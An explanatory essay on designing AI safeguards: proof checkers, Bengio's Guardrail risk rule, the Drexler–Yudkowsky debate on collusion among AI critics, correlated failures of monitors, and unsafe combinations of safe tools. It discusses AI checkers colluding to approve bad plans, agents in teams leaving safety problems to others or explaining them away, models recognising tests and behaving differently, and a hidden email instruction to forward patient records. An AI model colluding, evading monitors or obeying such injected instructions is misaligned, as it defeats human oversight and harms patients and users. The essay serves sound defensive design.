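It takes 23 divisions to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by trying the prime numbers in order. One multiplication confirms it, no matter who or what suggested the two numbers. When an answer is this easy to check, people can take it from a system they don't trust at all.

Machine-checked proofs are the strongest example. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof of a formal statement only if every step follows from the rules. AlphaProof sometimes needed days to find a proof, but checking a finished proof is quick and mechanical. Even if the prover is a huge general model with unknown goals, a correct checker will reject any proof it offers of a false statement. People therefore need to trust only the checker, which can be a fairly small program.

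Some planning problems allow a similar division of work. Suppose a program is looking for the cheapest route for a power line and has found one that costs €500 million. If it can prove that every route with a tunnel costs at least €600 million, it can discard those routes without examining each one. This method is called branch and bound. An AI system can suggest which group of routes to examine next and what lower limit on their cost the program should try to prove. Bad suggestions waste time, but the program still finds the cheapest route if it runs to the end, because it discards nothing without proof.

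A checker guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from what people wanted. Engineers might prove that a grid survives the loss of any one line at loads up to 40 gigawatts. If a heatwave raises the load to 45 gigawatts, the proof is still correct but no longer shows that the grid would survive losing a line. Many important questions can't be stated formally. Nobody can prove that publishing a certain laboratory method won't help a terrorist, or prove from a molecule's structure that a drug is safe. For these questions, a safeguard has to estimate what would happen.

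### Predicting harm

Drexler suggests training a model to predict which actions people would approve of. It could learn from news, fiction, court records and moral philosophy. Volunteers could then try to fool it, and its mistakes would become new training examples. The model could flag a plan whose intended results are bad, but it could easily miss a side effect that nobody foresaw, because it would be trained to predict how people judge events rather than the events themselves.

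Bengio and colleagues propose a safeguard, the Guardrail, that also predicts the event. It relies on their Scientist AI Predictor, the broad predictor that they hope to train without any stake in the outcome. Designers first describe a harmful event *H* in ordinary language. Before the system releases an output, the Predictor estimates the probability of *H* twice: once if the system releases the output and once if it withholds it. Program code converts both probabilities to log-odds, where

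logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and calculates the excess:

excess = logit(*p* if released) − logit(*p* if withheld).

If the excess is equal to or greater than a threshold *α*, the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the output. With a threshold of 1, the rule gives these results:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in percentage points | Excess log-odds | Decision |
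|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 | Withhold |
| 20% | 22% | 2 | 0.12 | Release |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 0.98 | Release |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0002 | 1.10 | Withhold |

The Guardrail blocks the first output and releases the second, although in 1,000 such situations the first would cause about nine extra disasters and the second about twenty. A limit of one percentage point on added risk would have reversed both decisions.

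Log-odds track the factor by which the odds change, so a threshold of 1 lets an output multiply the odds of harm by just under 2.72. This makes the rule very sensitive when the harm is otherwise rare, which is useful for catastrophes. An output that makes a very unlikely disaster ten times as likely deserves attention even if the disaster is still unlikely. But the rule is lax when the risk is already high, and the third row shows that it lets a single output double a risk of 20%. In the last row, the rule blocks an output that adds two chances in a million of harm. That may be right for a pandemic, but it is far too strict for a minor harm like a broken window.

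Bengio and colleagues set a minimum probability for some of these calculations to avoid infinite log-odds. If designers applied a minimum of one in 100,000 here, the rule would not detect any change in the last row. They could also combine a limit on log-odds with one on percentage points and withhold any output that exceeds either limit. No formula can determine how much extra risk is acceptable, so someone has to choose the thresholds for each kind of harm.

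The designers also have to choose *H*. If they define it as "more than a thousand people die", the Guardrail will release an output that is certain to kill exactly ten people. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question.

They also assume that withholding an output is the cautious option. But a doctor might urgently need to know the safe dose of an antidote that can also kill. If *H* covers only misuse of the answer, the calculation leaves out the risk that the patient dies because the answer was withheld. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a system which acts in the world needs a cautious default action instead of just withholding its output.

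Finally, outputs that are each acceptable alone can together create an unacceptable risk. Suppose ten outputs each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.9, and each passes its check. If the increases add, the ten together raise the risk from 0.1% to 89%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget that every output draws on, like the spending limit on the transformer orders, but they leave the details to future work.

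### Could the checkers collude?

A spending limit or a proof checker works the same way whatever the system it checks is trying to achieve. Critics and harm predictors have to use judgement, so if they had goals of their own, they might approve one another's bad answers. Drexler thought that too many AI safety researchers treated this as inevitable among very capable systems. He argued against this view in his 2019 report and again in a 2022 forum post. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

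Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier if the plan can succeed without all of them. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many systems with different training and opposing jobs, and let information pass only through a few narrow channels. They can also use each system as a fixed model that answers one question and keeps no memory of it, so it can't reward or punish another system for what it did earlier. Drexler expects designers to want most of this anyway, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers. Variety also helps because copies of a system share its design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out.

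A simple game shows why it helps to have many critics that differ from one another. Suppose two critics have found a dangerous flaw in a plan that would serve each critic's own goals, and they decide separately whether to report it. A critic that reports the flaw gets 1 point. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points, but if only one keeps quiet, it gets nothing. A critic scores better on average by keeping quiet if the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. With 20 critics, suppose a single report is enough to stop the plan. If the others decide independently, keeping quiet scores better only if each of them is more than 94% likely to keep quiet. But if the other 19 are copies of one model and always decide alike, the threshold drops back to one-third.

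One reader of the 2022 post objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes a coup more likely. But a coup can succeed even if only some of the circle joins, so adding critics helps only if a few reports, or ideally just one, can stop the plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, gave the best-known reply to Drexler's post. He thought it was hubris to expect 20 entities much smarter than people to betray one another when they could all do better by cooperating. Each could simulate a range of systems that the others might be, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and join in if the estimate was high enough. He expected such systems to be able to reach the 94% in the game. People couldn't join the agreement because they can't predict the systems nearly as well as the systems can predict one another.

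Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that people could use them to prevent stronger systems from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler answered that systems limited to bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering and strategic planning, and that people could use them to build strong defences first. He added that he had claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, so refuting him would require showing that every arrangement fails. He is right about the logic, but people who depend on a particular arrangement need to know whether it resists collusion, and the exchange produced no test for that.

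David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes under the name davidad, took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that in a two-player game, collusion becomes almost certain as the systems become more intelligent. His example was AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He also favoured using AI systems as in branch and bound, where their suggestions affect how fast a program finds the answer but not whether the answer is correct. He thought such suggestions would be a very poor way for the systems to coordinate or gain power.

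### What narrow checkers would miss

Yudkowsky's argument applies only to systems that prefer some outcomes to others and can model one another well enough to rely on an unspoken agreement. A power-flow simulator does neither, and it has no information about the program that compares invoices with budgets. Twenty checkers of this kind can't conspire, even if a conspiracy would benefit the system they check. But his argument applies in full if the grid company uses a powerful general model for the same twenty roles.

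The limits that keep a narrow checker from conspiring also keep it from noticing most kinds of harm. Suppose a pesticide-design system orders ingredients for a compound that would also work as a nerve agent. The order is within budget, the supplier is on the approved list, and a machine-checked proof confirms that the reactor won't overheat. All three checkers are right, but none covers poisoning. To stop the order, the company needs a checker built to detect chemical weapons, or one with enough general knowledge to recognize the danger.

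Adding narrow checkers one by one works well when people can list the dangers beforehand. Aviation engineers have largely done this, starting with crashes into the ground and then adding collisions with other aircraft. A grid company can probably list most of its dangers too, because engineers have run power grids for over a century. A company that uses AI to invent new chemicals or organisms can't, since the worst danger may be one nobody has thought of.

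Bengio and colleagues make their Predictor broad so that it can recognise such dangers, and rely on its training to keep it from having any goals. Yudkowsky, in his reply to Drexler, said he would rather build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it begins to reason about minds. Although he expected this approach to fail, he considered it safer than a set of systems that look for one another's deceptions, because those systems have to reason about minds and deception all the time.

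His objection is weaker against a checker that looks only for dangerous chemicals, because that task requires extensive knowledge of poisons but none of deception. A company could use a narrow checker for each danger it can name and a broad predictor for the rest. As long as a refusal from either is enough to stop an order, even an untrustworthy predictor couldn't override a narrow checker's refusal.

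## Do several monitors fail independently?

Monitors are systems or people that inspect an AI system's outputs and can report or block them. An owner who uses several hopes that each will catch what the others miss. If three monitors each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose 30% of each monitor's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss the same faults, such as a gap in the data they all learned from. Those shared misses are 3% of all faults, so the three monitors together miss about 3%, thirty times as many as when their misses are unrelated.

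Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. In one of his examples, two pressure sensors measure through the same tap. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor detects high pressure, even if both work. He notes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location.

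The 3% figure comes from the beta-factor model. Its one extra number, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. The model assumes that every component fails whenever that cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*. If each of *n* monitors misses a share *p* of faults, they jointly miss about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*.

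With *p* = 10%, this gives:

| Monitors | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if β = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

The second monitor helps a lot, but all later ones together improve the result by only another half a percentage point. To get below 3%, the owner has to make the monitors more accurate or less alike. The model is crude, since a real cause might affect two monitors but not the third.

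Extra monitors also produce more false alarms. Suppose that each of the three wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, and that any one monitor can stop an action. A million harmless actions then produce about 29,700 false alarms, because 1 − 0.99³ is 2.97%. If the system also takes 100 harmful actions and the monitors catch 97, only about one alarm in 300 is real. The owner could require flags from two monitors to stop an action, which would cut the false alarms to about 300. But even fully independent monitors would then miss 2.8% of faults instead of 0.1%.

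### Programs written separately

Software engineers have already tested the assumption of independence. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs all of them and takes the majority's answer. This should hide individual mistakes as long as the teams make different ones. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a reference program.

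Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, some overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same error.

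Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and across several agents.

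Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Most of this gain came from outvoting the worst programs. One program failed 10,469 times by itself, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, so groups that shared the geometry mistake did hardly better than a single program that made it.

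### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can also work as monitors, but their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was more common between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

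In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks will tend to approve them.

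More recent work has looked at larger groups. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

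*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation),

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Human annotators did better on this measure, with between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions. However, Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the models' "errors" were probably reasonable minority readings, so the result may exaggerate how often monitors would all miss a clear fault.

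Models also fail together in mathematics, where answers are clearer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. This was about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the result suggests that an owner can't work out how often all the monitors will fail together just by comparing them in pairs.

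An error in the answer key would look exactly like a shared mistake, but such errors don't seem to explain most of the correlation, at least in one related case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models tended to misjudge the same estimation questions in the same direction. The answer key was suspect for 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

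How well several monitors work together also depends on how the owner combines their judgments. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote overrules a lone model even when its objection is correct. Letting any one monitor stop an action avoids this, but then every false alarm also stops an action.

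Buying monitors from different companies may reduce shared failures less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

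This is because joint misses depend on each monitor's accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of faults and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they jointly miss *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For monitors that each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each monitor's miss rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. An owner may therefore do better to buy a more accurate monitor than a merely different one. By the same formula, the 30% shared cause assumed earlier corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which is realistic for monitors of this kind.

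### What narrow systems share

These experiments all used general language models or agents built on them. Narrow systems could be much less alike, because they don't need to learn from the same text. For example, the grid company's power-flow simulator, satellite checks on construction and invoice checker have very little in common. A forged invoice doesn't change the satellite picture, and a cloud over the building site doesn't affect the simulator.

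But these three monitors also look for different things. The simulator can't detect a forged invoice, so it doesn't help protect the company against fraud. The monitors' miss rates multiply only for faults that every monitor could have caught. A company with three very different narrow monitors may therefore have only one layer of protection against each danger while believing it has three.

Narrow systems that check the same thing often share a source of data. The European weather centre's AI and physics-based forecasts, for example, start from the same estimate of current conditions, so an error in that estimate can spoil both. Two protein predictors from rival companies would probably learn from the same public collection of measured structures and do poorly on the same rare proteins.

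Many products that look narrow also share a base model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that having different vendors is weak evidence that products are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt the same base models and use the same tests. A fraud detector and a contract checker from two suppliers could both be adapted from one general model and have inherited its faults.

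Shared hardware can be a coupling factor too. If all the monitors run on the same type of chip in one data centre, a chip fault or power cut could stop them together. The damage then depends on how the grid company's ordering system handles a missing response. If it treats the absence of an objection as approval, every order goes through during the power cut. If it needs a fresh approval from each monitor, ordering stops until the power returns.

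### People as monitors

A person who has already seen an AI system's verdict may simply accept it. This can make people less independent as extra monitors than they seem, given that they learn differently from any AI system and run on different hardware. Suppose a system misses 10% of faults, and a reviewer working alone would also miss 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If the reviewer accepts half of the system's clearances without looking, 5.5% do.

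Seeing the AI system's results can still help reviewers. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists found more cancers with the system's help. The risk is greater when the system misses something and the reviewer has stopped searching. False alarms probably add to this risk, since someone who has to dismiss 300 for each real fault will find it hard to keep looking carefully.

People can also lose the skill that makes them useful as a backup. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards.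 The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, a hospital that measured its doctors' skill before buying the system would overestimate how well they could cope during a breakdown.

### Monitors that leave the checking to others

Monitors can also fail together because each one relies on the rest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, a manager divided the work among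 eight coders.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results in one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would do in another.

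Shared blind spots can't explain these gaps, because one copy of the same model did better alone. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute them to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real patient records. When teams discovered that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, and some agents left the problem to another agent or explained it away. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap in this task. In the news task, they accounted for only 16%, which could have been chance, so that gap must also have had other causes.

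Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task. The best remedy was to have the manager write down what a safe system had to do before dividing up the work, and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anybody's code. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents with every model. In the news task, it closed only part of the gap for one model. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

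When monitors rely on each other to catch faults, the effect can be as harmful as a common cause of failure. If three monitors each miss 10% of faults when working alone but 30% when they expect the others to check, they jointly miss 2.7% instead of 0.1%, even if their misses are otherwise unrelated. People and general agents have this problem. For example, an engineer who receives reports from twenty narrow monitors might easily assume that someone else is looking at the whole grid. A simple spending limit doesn't have this problem, because it checks every order the same way however many other monitors there are.

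### Reducing shared failures and testing for them

The grid company can list what each pair of monitors has in common, including base models, training data, live inputs, chips, suppliers and the people who maintain them, and then remove the similarities that matter most. A monitor that reads the load directly from a meter is a better check on a forecasting system than one that reads the system's report. The company can also update one monitor at a time, so that a bad update doesn't disable all of them. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI system's, and regularly work without the system to keep in practice. One person should be responsible for the safety of the whole grid and have the authority to stop work.

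The company can measure how often its monitors still fail together by planting known faults among ordinary work. Suppose it hides 1,000 faulty orders among real ones, with a safeguard that cancels them before delivery, and each of three monitors misses about 100. If the monitors were independent, about one order would get past all three. If 30 do, the monitors share a weakness, and the company can examine those orders to identify it. Counting the orders that get past all three also avoids the problem that Chen found with comparing pairs.

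Showing that joint failures are rare takes many more planted faults. Even if the monitors together catch all of 3,000 faults, the company can be only 95% confident that they jointly miss fewer than one in 1,000. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 random tests, yet 21 failed later. Faults that nobody has thought of won't be in the test, and language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

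Gorbett and colleagues offer a test for shared mistakes that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It gives two monitors a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A monitor that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both monitors accept both, they have made the same mistake. When two models agreed that a claim was true, the claim was false in up to 37% of cases, and this test could prove a rate of at least 11%. It can't detect cases where both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one. A company could use it on everyday work between rounds of planted faults. It would need to repeat both tests whenever a supplier updates a model, because the update may introduce faults that the other monitors share.

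## Can parts that are each safe make an unsafe whole?

A composite is a set of AI systems, often with people among them, in which the output of one becomes the input of another. A composite can do harm even when every component works as intended, so perfect monitors on each component could still miss the harm.

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an assistant with two tools, one that reads patient records and one that sends email. The security team finds that the record reader shows records only to staff who may see them and can't send anything out of the hospital. The email tool can send any text to any address, but it has no access to confidential files. Neither tool can leak a record on its own. But a nurse can ask the assistant to use both to send Mrs Novak's test results to her doctor. If the assistant picks the wrong name from the address book, a stranger gets the results, even though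 both tools worked correctly.

### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of case. A capability is something a system can do, such as reading records. A rule has one or more capabilities as preconditions and adds another capability only when all of them are present. The closure of a starting set of capabilities is everything a system can reach from it by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

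Three rules are enough to describe the hospital:

1. Logging in as a nurse makes it possible to read records.
2. Reading records makes it possible to copy their text.
3. Copying a record's text and sending email together make it possible to leak the record.

| Starting set | Rule 1 adds | Rule 2 adds | Rule 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Reading records | Copying text | Nothing |
| Sending email | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
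| Both | Reading records | Copying text | Leaking a record |

No single rule mentions both logging in and sending email, so a reviewer who only looked for such a rule would miss the leak. Finding it requires tracing the rules through to their final result.

The proof of the theorem needs just three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Only *f* is forbidden. The closures are

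cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

The first two sets are safe, but their union is not. This couldn't happen if every rule had only one precondition. Any chain of rules leading to *f* would then start from a single capability, and any component with that capability would be unsafe by itself.

Spera acknowledges that the theorem is elementary. He calls the example "intentionally minimal" and notes that security researchers have studied this way of gaining forbidden access for decades. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up, derives the same result from a one-rule program in Datalog, a simple logic language for databases. He claims novelty only for applying the result to AI systems that developers assemble from separately tested parts. He also has a commercial interest in this application, since he works for the company Minerva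 CQ and, according to a footnote, a provisional patent protects the method.

The theorem shows that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. In the hospital example, engineers who know about the danger can remove it by changing one tool. If they replace the email tool with one that delivers only to addresses inside the building, the third rule no longer applies. Spera therefore overstates the result when he writes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". Testing the original tools separately, though, could never have shown that they were safe together.

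### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera looked for rules with several preconditions in 900 records of multi-tool tasks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench, two public benchmarks from 2023. In 42.6% of the records (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities at the same time.

A joint dependency can be harmless. In Spera's example, an assistant planning a trip to Paris can work out the best price only when it has all three preconditions: the traveller's profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels. Spera did not count how many of the dependencies in the 900 records led to harm, so the 42.6% is not an estimate of how often safe tools combine into unsafe systems.

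He also measured how often planners start steps too early. A simple planner that considered prerequisites one at a time did this in 38.2% of the records with joint dependencies, as if it had priced a trip before searching for hotels. A planner that used the full rules couldn't make this error, because it waits for every precondition by design. The comparison is a good reason to include joint rules in a model of what tools can do, but it isn't evidence that the model prevents leaks.

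The 42.6% figure is fairly rough. A program inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked it on a sample of 50 records, with an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1. Tasks that need several tools are also the most likely to have joint dependencies, so the share is probably lower in everyday use. *Capability Safety as Datalog* confusingly attributes the same percentages to sessions at a telecom company.

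### What can anyone certify?

If the hospital knows every rule, it can compute a closure quickly. A program gives each rule a counter, set to the rule's number of preconditions. Whenever the program reaches a new capability, it subtracts one from the counter of each rule that needs that capability. A rule fires when its counter reaches zero. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* preconditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with up to five preconditions each, that is about 51,000 simple steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

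A single run that shows a set of capabilities is safe also shows that every subset is safe, because adding a capability never removes anything from the closure. A company with 40 tools could form about 1.1 trillion groups from them. If the closure of all 40 contains nothing forbidden, none of those groups can reach anything forbidden.

Deciding what to do is harder when the full set is unsafe. Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. In the hospital, logging in and sending email form such a set. With a complete list, the hospital could approve any combination that doesn't contain one of the listed sets.

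Under Spera's definitions, checking whether a given set of capabilities is minimally unsafe takes only one more closure run than the set has members. The first run shows whether the set is unsafe, and the others, each leaving out a different member, show whether it is minimal. A set of five capabilities therefore needs six runs. Spera is mistaken in stating that this problem is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast general method.

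The length of the list can be a problem, though. Suppose a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients, and a different pair of the 40 tools can supply each one. Every choice of one tool per ingredient is then a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, of them. The company can avoid most of this work by computing the closure only for the combinations it wants to use.

It should also leave the computing to a program. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), applies the method to a telecom company with separate AI agents for billing, service and payments. The company forbids them to export customer accounts in bulk. Spera reports that each agent is safe alone, but that the billing and payments agents together can carry out the export.

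Spera's table of rules implies something worse, that each of the three agents can reach the bulk export alone. All three can interpret a customer's request and look up the customer. Interpreting the request gives access to the billing history, and the two capabilities together give access to the payment details. The billing history and payment details then allow the bulk export. Spera lists two minimal unsafe sets, but his rules produce five. His algorithm would have found the mistake in about 24 steps. The paper also projects that the method would be worth $20.7 million a year to a large telecom company, which Spera says is an estimate and not a measurement.

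### Rules that nobody has written down

A closure includes only what follows from the rules people thought to include. If the hospital's engineers forget that staff can copy text out of a record, their program will certify the two tools as safe together, even if such copying makes the combination unsafe.

To find missing rules, the engineers have to consider which tools might interact. For 40 tools, they could start with the pairs, but some dangers need three tools or more. The number of groups rises very fast:

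| Groups to consider | Number | Time at one hour per group |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 780 | 20 working weeks |
| Triples | 9,880 | 5 working years |
| Groups of any size | About 1.1 trillion | 550 million working years |

Narrow systems make this search much easier, because most of them can't use one another's outputs. A weather model can't process a patient record, for example. If each of the 40 tools can accept output from only three others, there are at most 120 connections to examine. A general language model can accept almost any text and turn it into almost any other, so it may connect tools that nobody meant to connect. People can also connect tools by hand, as when a nurse copies a record from one screen into an email on another.

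Even a complete set of rules can be too crude. The hospital wants the assistant to send test results to patients, but the same capabilities let it send them to strangers. The closure contains both, so the method either blocks the useful service or allows the leak. The engineers would have to split "sending email" into finer capabilities, such as sending to a patient's registered address and sending to any address. Spera acknowledges that the method doesn't directly cover capabilities that change meaning with context, work only some of the time, or can later be revoked.

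It also handles quantities badly. Suppose 40 narrow systems each charge a set of batteries when electricity is cheap. Each can draw up to 10 megawatts, and their shared supply line can carry 300. When the price drops, they all start at once and draw 400 megawatts. Any 31 of them can overload the line, so describing the danger with joint rules would take a separate rule for each of about 273 million groups of 31, while a program could add up the loads with one line of code.

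### Contracts, separation and tests

Engineers in other fields often deal with these problems by giving each component a contract. It states what the component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers check every component against its own contract, then check that the other components' guarantees satisfy its assumptions. Finally, they check that all the guarantees together give the result they want from the whole system. The hospital might use these contracts:

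| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Record reader | The person logged in is the person at the keyboard | It shows only records that this person may see, and labels them confidential |
| Assistant | The labels on its inputs are correct | Any text it bases on a labelled record keeps the label |
| Email tool | The labels and the registered addresses are correct | It sends labelled text only to the patient or the patient's doctors |

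With the original email tool, the engineers would have noticed the problem before connecting anything. That tool was safe only if nobody gave it confidential text, and all the record reader's output is confidential.

Airliners carry one system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and another that warns them when they are too close to the ground. Even if each passed its own tests, the two could give a pilot contradictory instructions if the traffic system called for a descent without enough room below. Designers therefore supply the traffic system with the aircraft's height above the ground. When the aircraft is low, the system stops calling for descents, and warnings about the ground take priority over warnings about traffic.

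Contracts are harder to apply to language models, since nobody can prove that a model will always keep a label on confidential text. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents built from language models, proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. It argues that tests alone can't provide enough assurance, because the ways such agents can fail are too open-ended to list in advance. It also argues that no single layer of protection is enough, however well built. It cites VeriGuard as a promising combination of layers. VeriGuard verifies a policy in advance and then monitors the agent as it runs, and it stopped nearly all attacks in tests.

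Small chances of failure add up across a large composite. If each of 40 components breaks its guarantee on at most one request in 1,000, the chance that at least one does so on a given request could be as high as 4%. This limit holds whether or not the failures are related. A hospital that handles 1,000 requests a day could therefore have a broken guarantee on 40 of them, although many would do no harm.

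Another approach is to separate tools that are dangerous in combination. The hospital could give the record reader to one assistant and the email tool to another, with no connection between them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, finds that many failures begin where this kind of separation breaks down. For example, two assistants that share a memory or a store of recent documents are still connected. A filter between them may also fail once a system has rewritten the information. If the filter searches for patient numbers, it will miss a sentence saying that the mayor has cancer.

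Separation matters even more when a composite reads material from outside. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle* is about agents, but the same applies to a simple assistant that summarises incoming mail. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email to forward the last ten patient records. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Anthropic showing that such attacks become more harmful when a system combines untrusted text with powerful tools. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) found few defences against attacks that exploit combinations.

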